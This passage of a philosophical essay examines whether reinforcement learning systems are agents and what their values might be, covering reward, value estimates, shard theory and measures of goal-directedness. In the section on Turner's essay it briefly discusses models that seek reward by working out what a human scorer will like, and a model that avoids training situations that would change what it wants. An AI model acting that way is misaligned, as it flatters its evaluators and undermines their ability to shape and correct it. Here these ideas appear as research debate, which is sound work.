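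AlphaZero and a language model agent that repairs software show how profiles can differ. Dung doesn't score either, but the criteria suggest roughly the following.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | AlphaZero | Language model agent that repairs software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking an outcome from many starting points; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their predicted outcomes | High within a game: it compares the positions its moves could lead to | At least moderate: it tries different routes to a working program |
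| Autonomy | Acting without prompting; at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Mixed: it learned by playing itself, but someone gave it the rules and starts each game | Mixed: it takes many steps alone, but someone usually sets the task |
| Effect on the world | Changing things without a person in between | Low: it changes only the state of a game | Moderate: it edits files and runs programs, often under supervision |
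| Long-term planning | Having learned to take steps that pay off later; longer plans score higher | High within a game, none beyond it | Moderate to high: it forms sub-goals and revises its plan |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them | Little or none | Uncertain: it can state and criticise reasons, but they may not be what produced its actions |

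If AlphaZero scores higher on goal-directedness and the language model agent scores higher on effect on the world, neither has more agency overall by Dung's rule. The comparison also depends on what the language model is connected to. Dung judged that a language model on its own lacked both autonomy and effect on the world, because it waited for a prompt and produced text that a person had to act on. If developers connect the same model to tools that edit files, its effect on the world increases without any change to its weights.

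The last row is the hardest to fill in. Dung's standard for beliefs requires states that can combine with each other and with different motives, and that change with new evidence. A language model agent that reads an error message and drops its first diagnosis seems to do something like this. But Timaite and Castelle point out that while it is easy to get a model to explain itself, it is doubtful how its explanations relate to its earlier outputs. A model's fluent account of its reasons is therefore weak evidence that it acted on those reasons.

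Dung's account still requires a yes-or-no judgement about goal-directedness. A system with none is not an agent, whatever its other abilities, and Dung uses a version of Dennett's test to decide whether a system has the minimal kind. The disputes about that test therefore apply to this judgement too. The account also depends partly on a system's history, since Dung follows Butlin in counting sensitivity to later benefits towards agency only if the system learned it.

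None of the five dimensions measures whether a system maintains itself, so Barandiaran and colleagues could say that Dung is grading the abilities of something that isn't an agent. They make a similar complaint about projects to build rational, emotional or conscious machines, which they say assume there is already an agent to have these properties. Dung can reply that the profile shows much more about how AI systems differ, whereas the three conditions currently put almost all of them in one class.

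### The verdict on the four maze runners

None of the four systems is an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. The planning program fails them, as the hand-written table does, because no amount of searching gives it a stake in finding the exit. The Q-learning network would have failed them even during training. Formosa and colleagues would also deny that any of the four has genuine agency.

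Popa would not count the hand-written table as an agent, because it only carries out what a programmer specified. The planning program could count as a minimal agent, and perhaps the Q-learning network too, but the goal of reaching the exit would belong to the people who set it. For Timaite and Castelle, whether the runners are agents depends on whether anyone treats them as answerable for what they do, so examining the runners wouldn't settle the question.

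Dung's criteria rank the four runners. All four have minimal goal-directedness if treating them as seeking the exit helps predict their moves. The copying network ranks slightly above the table because it learned its moves. The Q-learning network ranks higher still because it learned to take steps that lead to reward later. The planning program ranks highest because it also chooses moves by comparing where they lead.

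An engineer would have to rebuild the top-ranked runner's body, not its search, to make it an agent by the standards of Barandiaran and colleagues. Its parts would have to decay unless its own activity kept renewing them, and the exit would have to lead to something those parts needed.

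## What could count as the values of a reinforcement learning system

People who agree that a trained system is an agent can still disagree about whether it has values and what they are. The obvious candidate is the reward function, which engineers write to express what they want the system to achieve. The system's values might instead be the value estimates it has learned, or its learned tendencies to favour certain outcomes in certain situations.

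These candidates can differ even in the two-cell corridor, where the frozen Q-learner keeps leaving after the reward for leaving has become negative.

### Can a reward function express every goal?

The case for counting reward as a system's values often starts from Sutton's *reward hypothesis*. It holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward, received over time. Abel and colleagues list this hypothesis among the three dogmas they identify in reinforcement learning, but they think it has served the field well and recommend caution rather than giving it up.

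They rely on an analysis by Michael Bowling and others, who treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible outcomes. A suitable reward function then exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat time.

One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so that one is better or they are equally good. Some philosophers deny that happiness and justice are always comparable in this way. Another axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. Suppose someone can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But if the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people go for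 the $5 million. If $u$ is the worth of each prize in millions, the first choice implies

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second implies the reverse. No way of assigning numbers to the prizes makes both choices maximise the expected total.

A system could have irrational values, so it matters little here if these choices are irrational. More seriously, the hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down as a reward function, and the system may not value those goals. Similarly, a school could write down exactly what it wants its pupils to care about, and mark them accordingly, without the pupils ever coming to care about it.

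### Reward as the basis of desire

In 2004, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a closer link between reward and wanting. According to Haas, Schroeder's theory identifies desires with states of the brain's reward system, much as chemists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O. On this theory, wanting your father to be happy for its own sake means representing his happiness in a way that makes it a reward for you. The theory doesn't cover things people want only as a means to something else, such as taking the bus to help the environment.

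Haas defends a rival theory, on which desiring something means attributing either reward or expected value to it, whether or not one is aware of doing so. On this theory, the corridor system might desire to move right from s1, whereas on Schroeder's theory it could at most desire the exit.

Schroeder's theory is hard to apply to the corridor system because the system's reward comes from outside it. An animal's surroundings do not supply rewards, so its brain has to turn the taste of an apple into one. Haas mentions a proposal that people also generate rewards by measuring their distance from goals they have set themselves, such as getting married. The corridor system instead receives a 10 from a rule that someone else wrote, and after training it may receive no reward at all. Schroeder's theory would then seem to imply that it has no desires. On Haas's theory it could still have some, because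 it still acts on expected values, but it is odd to say that it wants the means to an end when it no longer wants any end.

### Sripada's argument about responsibility

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes the reward function as the agent's "North Star", which determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. On this account, a designer or biology has to specify the reward function in advance, because an agent can't learn which actions are good without some standard of success.

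Biology need not specify every object of desire. A child may be born disposed to find athletic displays and time with family rewarding, and become attached to the Detroit Lions football team by watching games with their father. The Lions then become a source of reward, while the basis on which the child forms such attachments stays fixed.

Sripada concludes that agents of this kind can't be truly morally responsible. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might go to the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where they are. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. Similarly, an agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes can't knowingly and competently choose good ones. It can't learn to do so either, because learning fits its actions to the reward function without changing that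 function.

The argument doesn't assume that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, as some well-known arguments against moral responsibility do. It also applies to people if they are reinforcement learning agents. Sripada defends a model of this kind in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), but treats whether people are such agents as an open empirical question.

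Sripada considers several ways out:

- The agent could live in a much larger world. It would have more to choose from, but the same function would rank the options.
- It could act partly at random, but this would only make it less predictable.
- It could learn its reward function. It would then need a higher-order reward function to judge the candidates, and someone would have to specify that one in advance.
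- Its reward could be for doing whatever morality requires, which it would work out by reasoning. But another agent's reward could be for doing whatever serves its own interests. That agent might see that morality forbids deception and still have no motive to stop deceiving people.
- Its aims might converge on the right ones with experience, as the beliefs of people with different starting points converge when they see enough evidence. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to value estimates, which do improve with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

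These replies are convincing if the reward function is the agent's final standard. But Sripada's definition of competence assumes that it is, because it counts a choice as competent only if the choice serves the reward function. Suppose engineers train a system until it always goes to the cheese, freeze it, and then edit the reward function to reward only grapes. The system still goes to the cheese. By Sripada's definition it now acts either incompetently or in ignorance, even though it hasn't changed and the edited function has no effect on it. It seems more natural to say that it is still good at getting cheese.

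Sripada could answer that the reward function used in training is the one that counts. However, a policy can come out of training with a different aim. If the cheese in a maze was always in the same corner during training, heading for that corner would have earned as much reward as heading for the cheese, and researchers have found a maze-solving network with a tendency of this kind. The claim about aims therefore best fits a system that is still learning and has explored enough for reward to correct its other tendencies. For a frozen policy, the reward function explains at most where its aims came from.

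The conclusion about responsibility might still hold, since a frozen policy is even less able to revise its aims. But someone could also doubt that being unable to choose otherwise removes responsibility. A person too kind to ever knowingly torture a cat still seems to deserve some credit for being kind to cats.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner takes the opposite view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is best understood as something that changes a network during training, and that the resulting system need not represent or seek reward.

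A simple *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts a policy directly without using value estimates, shows how this can happen. Suppose a system has two actions, A and B, and stores one number for each, $h_A$ and $h_B$. The probability of choosing A is

$$\pi(A)=\frac{e^{h_A}}{e^{h_A}+e^{h_B}}$$

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. If the system chooses A and receives reward $r$, the method makes these changes, using the old probabilities:

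$$h_A \leftarrow h_A+\alpha r\,[1-\pi(A)],\qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B-\alpha r\,\pi(B)$$

With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, $h_A$ rises to 0.5 and $h_B$ falls to −0.5. The new probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

Now someone switches the reward off. The system goes on choosing A 73% of the time, just as it would have done with the reward on and learning stopped. Even if learning continues, a reward of 0 makes every change 0. (A Q-learner would react differently. If the corridor's exit stopped paying and the learner kept learning, its estimate for leaving s2 would halve each time it left.)

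The two-action system would also have moved towards A if both actions earned 1, because it happened to try A first. Over many runs such accidents cancel out, and the average change is towards higher expected reward. Engineers can therefore correctly say that the training process maximises reward, or tries to, but the system itself contains two numbers, neither of which stands for reward.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to this behaviour, which are presumably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes its reward. If it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training so far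 has given it a reason to want that. Expecting it to seek button presses is no more justified than expecting it to seek blue walls because it was trained in a blue room.

Proofs that a method converges on the best policy don't refute Turner, because they typically require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. A person who did that would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug there, if it were rewarding enough. But people don't try everything, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

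Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that do this. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model whose answers are scored by people. Such a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the scorer will like.

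Turner's essay answers a general form of this objection. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. And if a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This is a good answer as long as the system earns the same reward whichever of these it pursues. In Finnveden's example it doesn't, so a system that reasons about its scorer has a real advantage, if such reasoning ever arises in training.

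AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion coincide early in training, a system might come to want either or both. If it wants only to complete the task and can foresee how training would change it, it might avoid situations that would teach it to want reward.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, and had said in the original essay that he had not analysed systems that start as language models. Those systems are an important exception to the robot story because they are trained on text about reward before they receive any. Reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that they already do, so only experiments can show whether a particular model seeks reward.

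In *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, Max H agreed with Turner but made the narrower claim that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The two-action system establishes this claim, which needs only one example.

### Are value estimates values?

*Two notions of a goal*, an essay written partly in reply to Turner, distinguishes an agent's targets, the states it pursues, from the measure of success by which it learned to pursue them. Eating an ice cream might be a target, while reward supplies the measure. The essay agrees with Turner that reward is usually not a target, but argues that a system which is still learning does optimise for it. Such a system has to balance pursuing what it already knows to be good against looking for something better, and it seems able to compare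 the two only by a common measure of success. This argument holds for a system that estimates how much reward new information might bring, but not for a Q-learner that explores by making an occasional random move.

The essay also appeals to the idea that animals compare unlike options, such as food and rest, on a single scale of value. Sripada defends this idea in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), against critics who say that some processes produce action without using value and that different psychological systems don't share one scale. Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value in this sense, even though the activity of many neurons varies with how much someone values an option. If it doesn't, people have values without having anything like a Q-learner's table of estimates.

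A Q-learner has value estimates, but it may give a high estimate to an action that is only a means to an end, such as moving right from s1. The two-action system has no value estimates. In designs with a separate critic network, engineers can delete the critic after training without affecting what the policy does. If the critic's estimates were the system's values, deleting the critic would remove all the system's values without changing its behaviour.

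### Values as influences that depend on context

Turner and Quintin Pope developed an account in which human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts, rather than reward or estimates of it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, summarized the account in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Suppose seeing a friend smile triggers reward in someone's brain. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts become more likely in similar situations.

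*Shard theory* (2024), an essay that compares the theory with research on human learning, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby first learns to grab a juice pouch, and later to move around to find one. This learned influence, called a juice shard, can shape longer plans as the baby understands more of its surroundings. It still steers the baby towards juice, because reward strengthened thoughts about juice. If the baby grows up and considers having a wire implanted to stimulate the brain's reward system, the juice shard will count against the plan, because the implant would mean drinking less juice.

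The theory therefore explains how reward could shape people without becoming the only thing they want. It can also explain why someone on a diet avoids the sweets aisle. Seeing sweets would trigger a craving, and other shards can lead the person to plan a route where they won't see any.

One objection is that influencing decisions is not enough to make something a value. Reward gave the two-action system a leaning towards A that influences its decisions, but it would be absurd to say that the system values A. One can divide almost any learned policy into pieces that each affect behaviour in some contexts. Pope and Turner accept that they use the word "value" broadly, and would speak of a "doughnut shard" rather than say that someone's values include doughnuts.

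Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, defines ultimate values in nearly the opposite way, as abstract rules or goals that go beyond particular contexts and set the highest purposes of a person's life. By this definition, someone who is honest only at the office doesn't value honesty very much. *Shard theory* likewise argues that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but neglects "top-down" influences, which may make what people learn to value less tied to particular situations. For example, a person who becomes convinced that animals suffer on farms may start to shop, cook and vote differently, without separate rewards for each change.

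Pope and Turner could reply that a mature value consists of many shards, some of which make plans and operate across a wide range of situations. That is a more plausible account of human values. But then planning and generality, which a mere habit lacks, are much of what makes something a value.

### What separates a value from a habit

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) applies the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to moral judgement. Not all model-free behaviour is mere habit, since someone who refuses to tell even a harmless lie may be acting on a deep moral value. Still, several features make it more reasonable to say that a system is pursuing an outcome rather than just repeating a movement.

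One sign that a system values a result is that it finds another way to reach it when the usual route is blocked. If a bakery closes, a person who wants bread will look for it at another shop. Persisting in the same movement isn't enough. Haas mentions chickens that keep pecking at a feeder over hundreds of trials in which it gives them no seeds.

Another is that it weighs one aim against another. Suppose a planning program in a maze can either reach the exit, worth 10, on its third move, or pick up a coin worth 2 on its first move and reach the exit on its fifth. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the direct route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the detour is worth 2 + 0.6561 × 10 = 8.56, so the program takes the detour. If the coin were worth only 1, the detour would be worth 7.56 and the program would go straight to the exit.

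It should also respond to new information without having to learn each move again. Psychologists study this by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unpleasant to the rat away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, before tasting the food there again, its pressing depended on wanting the food. After a lot of practice, rats often keep pressing even though the food has become unpleasant.

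Suppose all four maze runners have come to take the detour for a coin worth 2.

| Runner | If the route is blocked | Weighing the coin against the exit | If the coin's worth falls to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written table | Makes the same moves | The programmer did it | Still takes the detour |
| Copying network | Makes the same moves | The skilled runner did it | Still takes the detour |
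| Q-learning network | Makes the same moves | Training combined both rewards into its estimates | Still takes the detour |
| Planning program | Finds another route once its model includes the blockage | It adds up the rewards on each route as it runs | Goes straight to the exit once its model includes the change |

Only the planning program behaves as if it cared about outcomes in all three respects. But pursuing an outcome flexibly may not be enough for having values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates the addiction. Such a person may find a new dealer when the old one disappears, weigh the price of the drug against the rent, and respond at once to news of a contaminated batch. Most people would still hesitate to say that the addict values the drug, because the addict wants it but wishes not to. None of the runners can approve or disapprove of what it seeks.

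### What each view of agency favours

On Dennett's view, a system's values are the outcomes that figure in the description that best predicts its behaviour, whether or not any number inside the system represents those outcomes. This favours learned tendencies, provided they form a useful pattern. The best description can change when learning stops. While the corridor system is still learning, "it wants reward" correctly predicts that it will eventually turn away from an exit that has started to reduce its reward. After learning stops, "it wants to leave" predicts its behaviour better.

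Those who think that agency depends on internal processes will look for an evaluation that the system uses to compare outcomes. The best example is the planning program's record of what each move earns. This record is a copy of the reward function, so Turner's argument against treating reward as an aim doesn't apply to the program in the same way. But whether the program seeks reward in Turner's sense depends on what the 10 beside the exit stands for. If it is a prediction of a signal, the program does seek reward, and it should stop going to the exit once it learns that someone has cut the reward wire. If it is a score for being at the exit, the program doesn't seek reward and will go there anyway. The Q-learning network has only its value estimates, which are a weaker candidate for values because they don't represent outcomes separately.

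On Butlin's account, past reward still explains the moves of a system whose policy is frozen, but this history doesn't settle whether the system values reward or the exit. For Kenton and colleagues, the training process, rather than the frozen policy, would be seeking reward.

Barandiaran and colleagues would say that none of the runners has values, because the standard for a runner's success comes from outside the runner. Max H doubted the systems of 2023 because of how they worked internally, so a later system might qualify by that test without having to keep itself alive.

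## Whether it is legitimate to call a system an agent within one domain

Max H doubted that the systems of 2023 had agency or values, but thought it often helps to model one as an agent within a particular domain. These positions are consistent because modelling a system this way means only that, over a stated range of situations, treating it as pursuing a certain goal predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

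People make such claims about things they don't consider agents. Someone playing an endgame against a table of stored chess moves may find it useful to think that the table wants to trap the king. A player who holds the process view, and so denies that the table is an agent, can still use this description to predict the table's moves, and would have reason to drop it only if the predictions were poor.

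A system can also be an agent when observers can't predict its behavior by attributing goals to it. Someone watching strangers play an unfamiliar game knows that they are agents, but may be unable to think of any goal that predicts their next move. Dennett comes closest to equating agency with this kind of predictability, since he counts reliable prediction as enough for real beliefs and desires.

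### Measuring how much a goal helps to predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Under this measure, a system's decisions are goal-directed to the extent that we can predict them well by supposing that the system is pursuing a given goal. The paper expresses the goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

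A goal alone doesn't settle what a system will do, because the system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the system could achieve. For each one, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how successful it is. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

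$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln\hat\pi(D\mid o_D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $U$ is the utility function, and $\hat\pi$ is any of the maximally random policies for $U$. For each decision $D$, the system observes $o_D$ and has $n_D$ options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system actually does.

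In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and turns one way. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The maximally random policies all have the form

$$\hat\pi(\text{towards})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ represents how reliably the mouse goes for the cheese. Suppose it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts this best has $\beta=\ln 2$, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's turns is

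$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always turns towards the cheese, the best policy predicts every turn with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

| How often the mouse turns towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
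| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always goes for it, and its behaviour is equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

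The score is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect. Suppose someone proposes that the mouse wants it to rain tomorrow. The chance of rain is the same whichever way the mouse turns, so the most random policy that achieves this chance is to turn left or right with equal probability. The proposed goal therefore predicts the mouse's turns no better than a coin toss, even if the mouse always turns left.

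Longer tasks allow higher scores because they involve more decisions to predict. If the route through the maze takes 30 moves, with four options and one best move at each step, all four maze runners score 30 × ln 4, or about 41.59, for the goal of reaching the exit.

A high score isn't enough to support a domain-limited claim, though, because it is measured only against random choice. A mouse with a simple reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. The reflex and the goal predict exactly the same turns, so neither is the better description. To separate them, an experimenter could put a wall in front of the cheese and leave a way round it. A mouse with only the reflex would push against the wall, while a mouse with the goal would take the detour.

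The agents-and-devices method compares explanations of behaviour based on goals with explanations based on reactions, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish the two for a single choice between two options. Any description of such simple behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Anyone who uses these methods has to decide what counts as the system, what its options are and which goals to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can avoid such choices, and that a system has agency only relative to a set of them, which they call a *reference frame*. They divide the conditions for agency given by Barandiaran and colleagues into four and try to show that each depends on a frame.

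An agent needs a boundary, but there are often several reasonable places to draw one. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may reasonably count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an engineer could draw a learning system's boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. The choice of boundary can affect which policy is best for the system.

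An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its collapse. Abel and colleagues rely here on the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on which variables a modeller includes. For example, if a mouse slips on ice on its way to some cheese and the modeller leaves the cheese out of the model, the test will identify the mouse's final position as its goal. If the modeller instead leaves out the mouse's choice of direction, the test will classify the final position as the decision.

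McGregor and colleagues proved that every behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary.

The remaining condition is that an agent adapts its behavior to its situation. The frozen Q-learning network makes different moves in different cells, which is adaptation if any change in output counts. But it always makes the same move in the same cell, so one could equally call it a fixed function that never adapts.

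Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The comparison with physics suggests a reply. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Speed is always relative to a frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because anyone who measures the passenger's speed from the platform will get 31. Agency could likewise be relative without being subjective.

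The comparison with speed has limits. A physicist can convert a speed from one frame to another by a simple rule, but Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, since they leave a mathematical definition of their frames to later work. Frames for agency also differ in quality. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) points out that someone who sees hidden intentions behind everything will predict poorly. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a basis for choosing between frames, in which case the choice wouldn't be arbitrary.

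There is also a simpler explanation for some of the examples. Whether a person of 1.80 metres is tall depends on a standard, but their height doesn't. Similarly, everyone can agree that the Q-learning network's moves vary from cell to cell and that its rule stays the same, and disagree only about whether to call this "adaptive". The argument does show that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question until someone says which standards they are using, but not that all standards are equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that the boundary of a living cell is up to the observer, because the cell builds it.

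This argument is weaker against the claim that a system is an agent within one domain than against the claim that it is simply an agent, because the domain-limited claim is already relative to a set of choices.

### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider the mouse's maze with the cheese removed. A mouse looking for cheese there does no better than one wandering at random, so we can't tell the two apart by their success. They object that the measure then makes any system goal-directed towards things it can't influence.

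They concede in a footnote that the score in this case is 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. It seems more natural to read the 0 as an absence of evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean that the goal is missing. Still, the example shows that pursuing something is different from being able to get it. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze is surely after something, but its score for obtaining cheese doesn't reflect this. Rajcic and Søgaard think that a newer measure by Everitt and others might help, because it first estimates what a system is capable of and then how far the system uses those capabilities.

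Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. It might want the cheese now or to claim it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The mouse's behaviour in one maze is compatible with many of these descriptions, and they doubt that we can define goals precisely enough to choose between such descriptions outside toy examples.

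An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. They used a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns, with the start in one top corner, the goal in the other and a cliff along the top edge between them. Wind sometimes blew the system one square towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and then four, scoring a policy that was optimal for the reward each time. Measured against that reward, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well when a goal is easy to reach. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for.

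The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate outcomes, it scores at least as highly for those outcomes as for the target. If the maze's exit opens off a single final cell, for example, each runner scores at least as highly for reaching that cell as for getting out. If we also allow goals about a system's own outputs, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because one possible goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model by goals about the text it writes would tell us little.

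Rajcic and Søgaard's last example adds a second mouse. The mice are competing for the cheese, and each can smell it and see what the other does. If one turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. The measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Game theory has methods for agents that respond to each other, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing. This is a serious limit for systems that deal with people or with each other, but not for a program playing a video game against an opponent that follows a fixed rule.

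Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe the fit between a formal model and a system, rather than a property of the system itself. If they are right, a high score can't prove that something is an agent. But a claim limited to one domain asserts only such a fit, which is an objective matter once we have chosen the model. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

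### What a domain-limited description must state

A claim about fit is legitimate if it is true and includes enough detail for someone else to check it. It needs to specify the boundary of the system, because otherwise two people could be describing different things. Someone describing AlphaZero should say whether they mean the network alone or the network with its search, and someone describing the corridor system should say whether it is still learning.

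The claim that a system is an agent also needs to be compared with other explanations of the system's behavior. Random choice is the weakest alternative, so beating it proves little. A stronger comparison would include simple reactions, such as the mouse's reflex, and more and less specific versions of the proposed goal.

A claim that a system is an agent within one domain should state how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than each rival description does, and where the goal predicts wrongly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that moved through grid mazes one step at a time, given the whole map as text. Some mazes contained a key that didn't open anything. About 97% of the model's moves in those mazes were optimal for reaching the goal square, so "it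 is trying to reach the goal" predicts its moves very well. However, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A description that added a slight attraction to keys would predict its moves better.

Finally, the claim must specify the range of situations it covers. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in the model's performance when they rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, so the same description can cover all of these cases. The model chose worse moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls, so the description is less accurate there. The range matters even for nearly identical systems. MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores.

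A complete claim about the four maze runners could go like this. After training, with every passage open, each runner makes 30 moves from the entrance, and "it is taking the shortest route to the exit" predicts all of them. Random choice would produce those moves with probability (1/4)<sup>30</sup>. "It keeps to the left-hand wall" fails when the runner first passes a dead end on its left. A list of the moves predicts them equally well but takes longer to state. The claim is as true of the hand-written table as of the planning program, and someone who thinks neither is an agent can accept it.

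### Pong with a hidden opponent

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth. A network trained on it by reinforcement learning scores highly, and "it is trying to get the ball past its opponent" is a good guide to how it plays. Someone might reasonably expect that description to remain a good guide if the opponent became invisible, since the ball would still be visible.

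In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) hid the opponent's paddle from a trained network while the opponent went on playing, and the network could no longer catch the ball. It had learned to position its own paddle from the height of the opponent's, which indicates the ball's height well because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. The researchers also built a second system that let people inspect and edit the information it used. They corrected the problem there by removing the system's access to the distance between the two paddles.

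In ordinary Pong, "the system tries to return the ball" and "the system positions its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle is" predict much the same movements. When the opponent is hidden, the system fails, and only the second description predicts this. The first was a legitimate description of ordinary play, but nothing in ordinary play justified extending it to a game with a hidden opponent.

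The problem also occurs in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier or only changed how they looked. One change, for example, stopped the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Every type of trained system they tested did significantly worse across the altered games overall, whereas human volunteers adapted far better.

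Even if we describe a system's goal correctly, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system competently pursues a known goal and has learned exactly what its decisions lead to in its training environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A gives a good result for 2 patients in 5, and B for 3 in 5. Blood pressure affects the disease, and the system must now treat patients who also take a drug that holds theirs at a fixed level.

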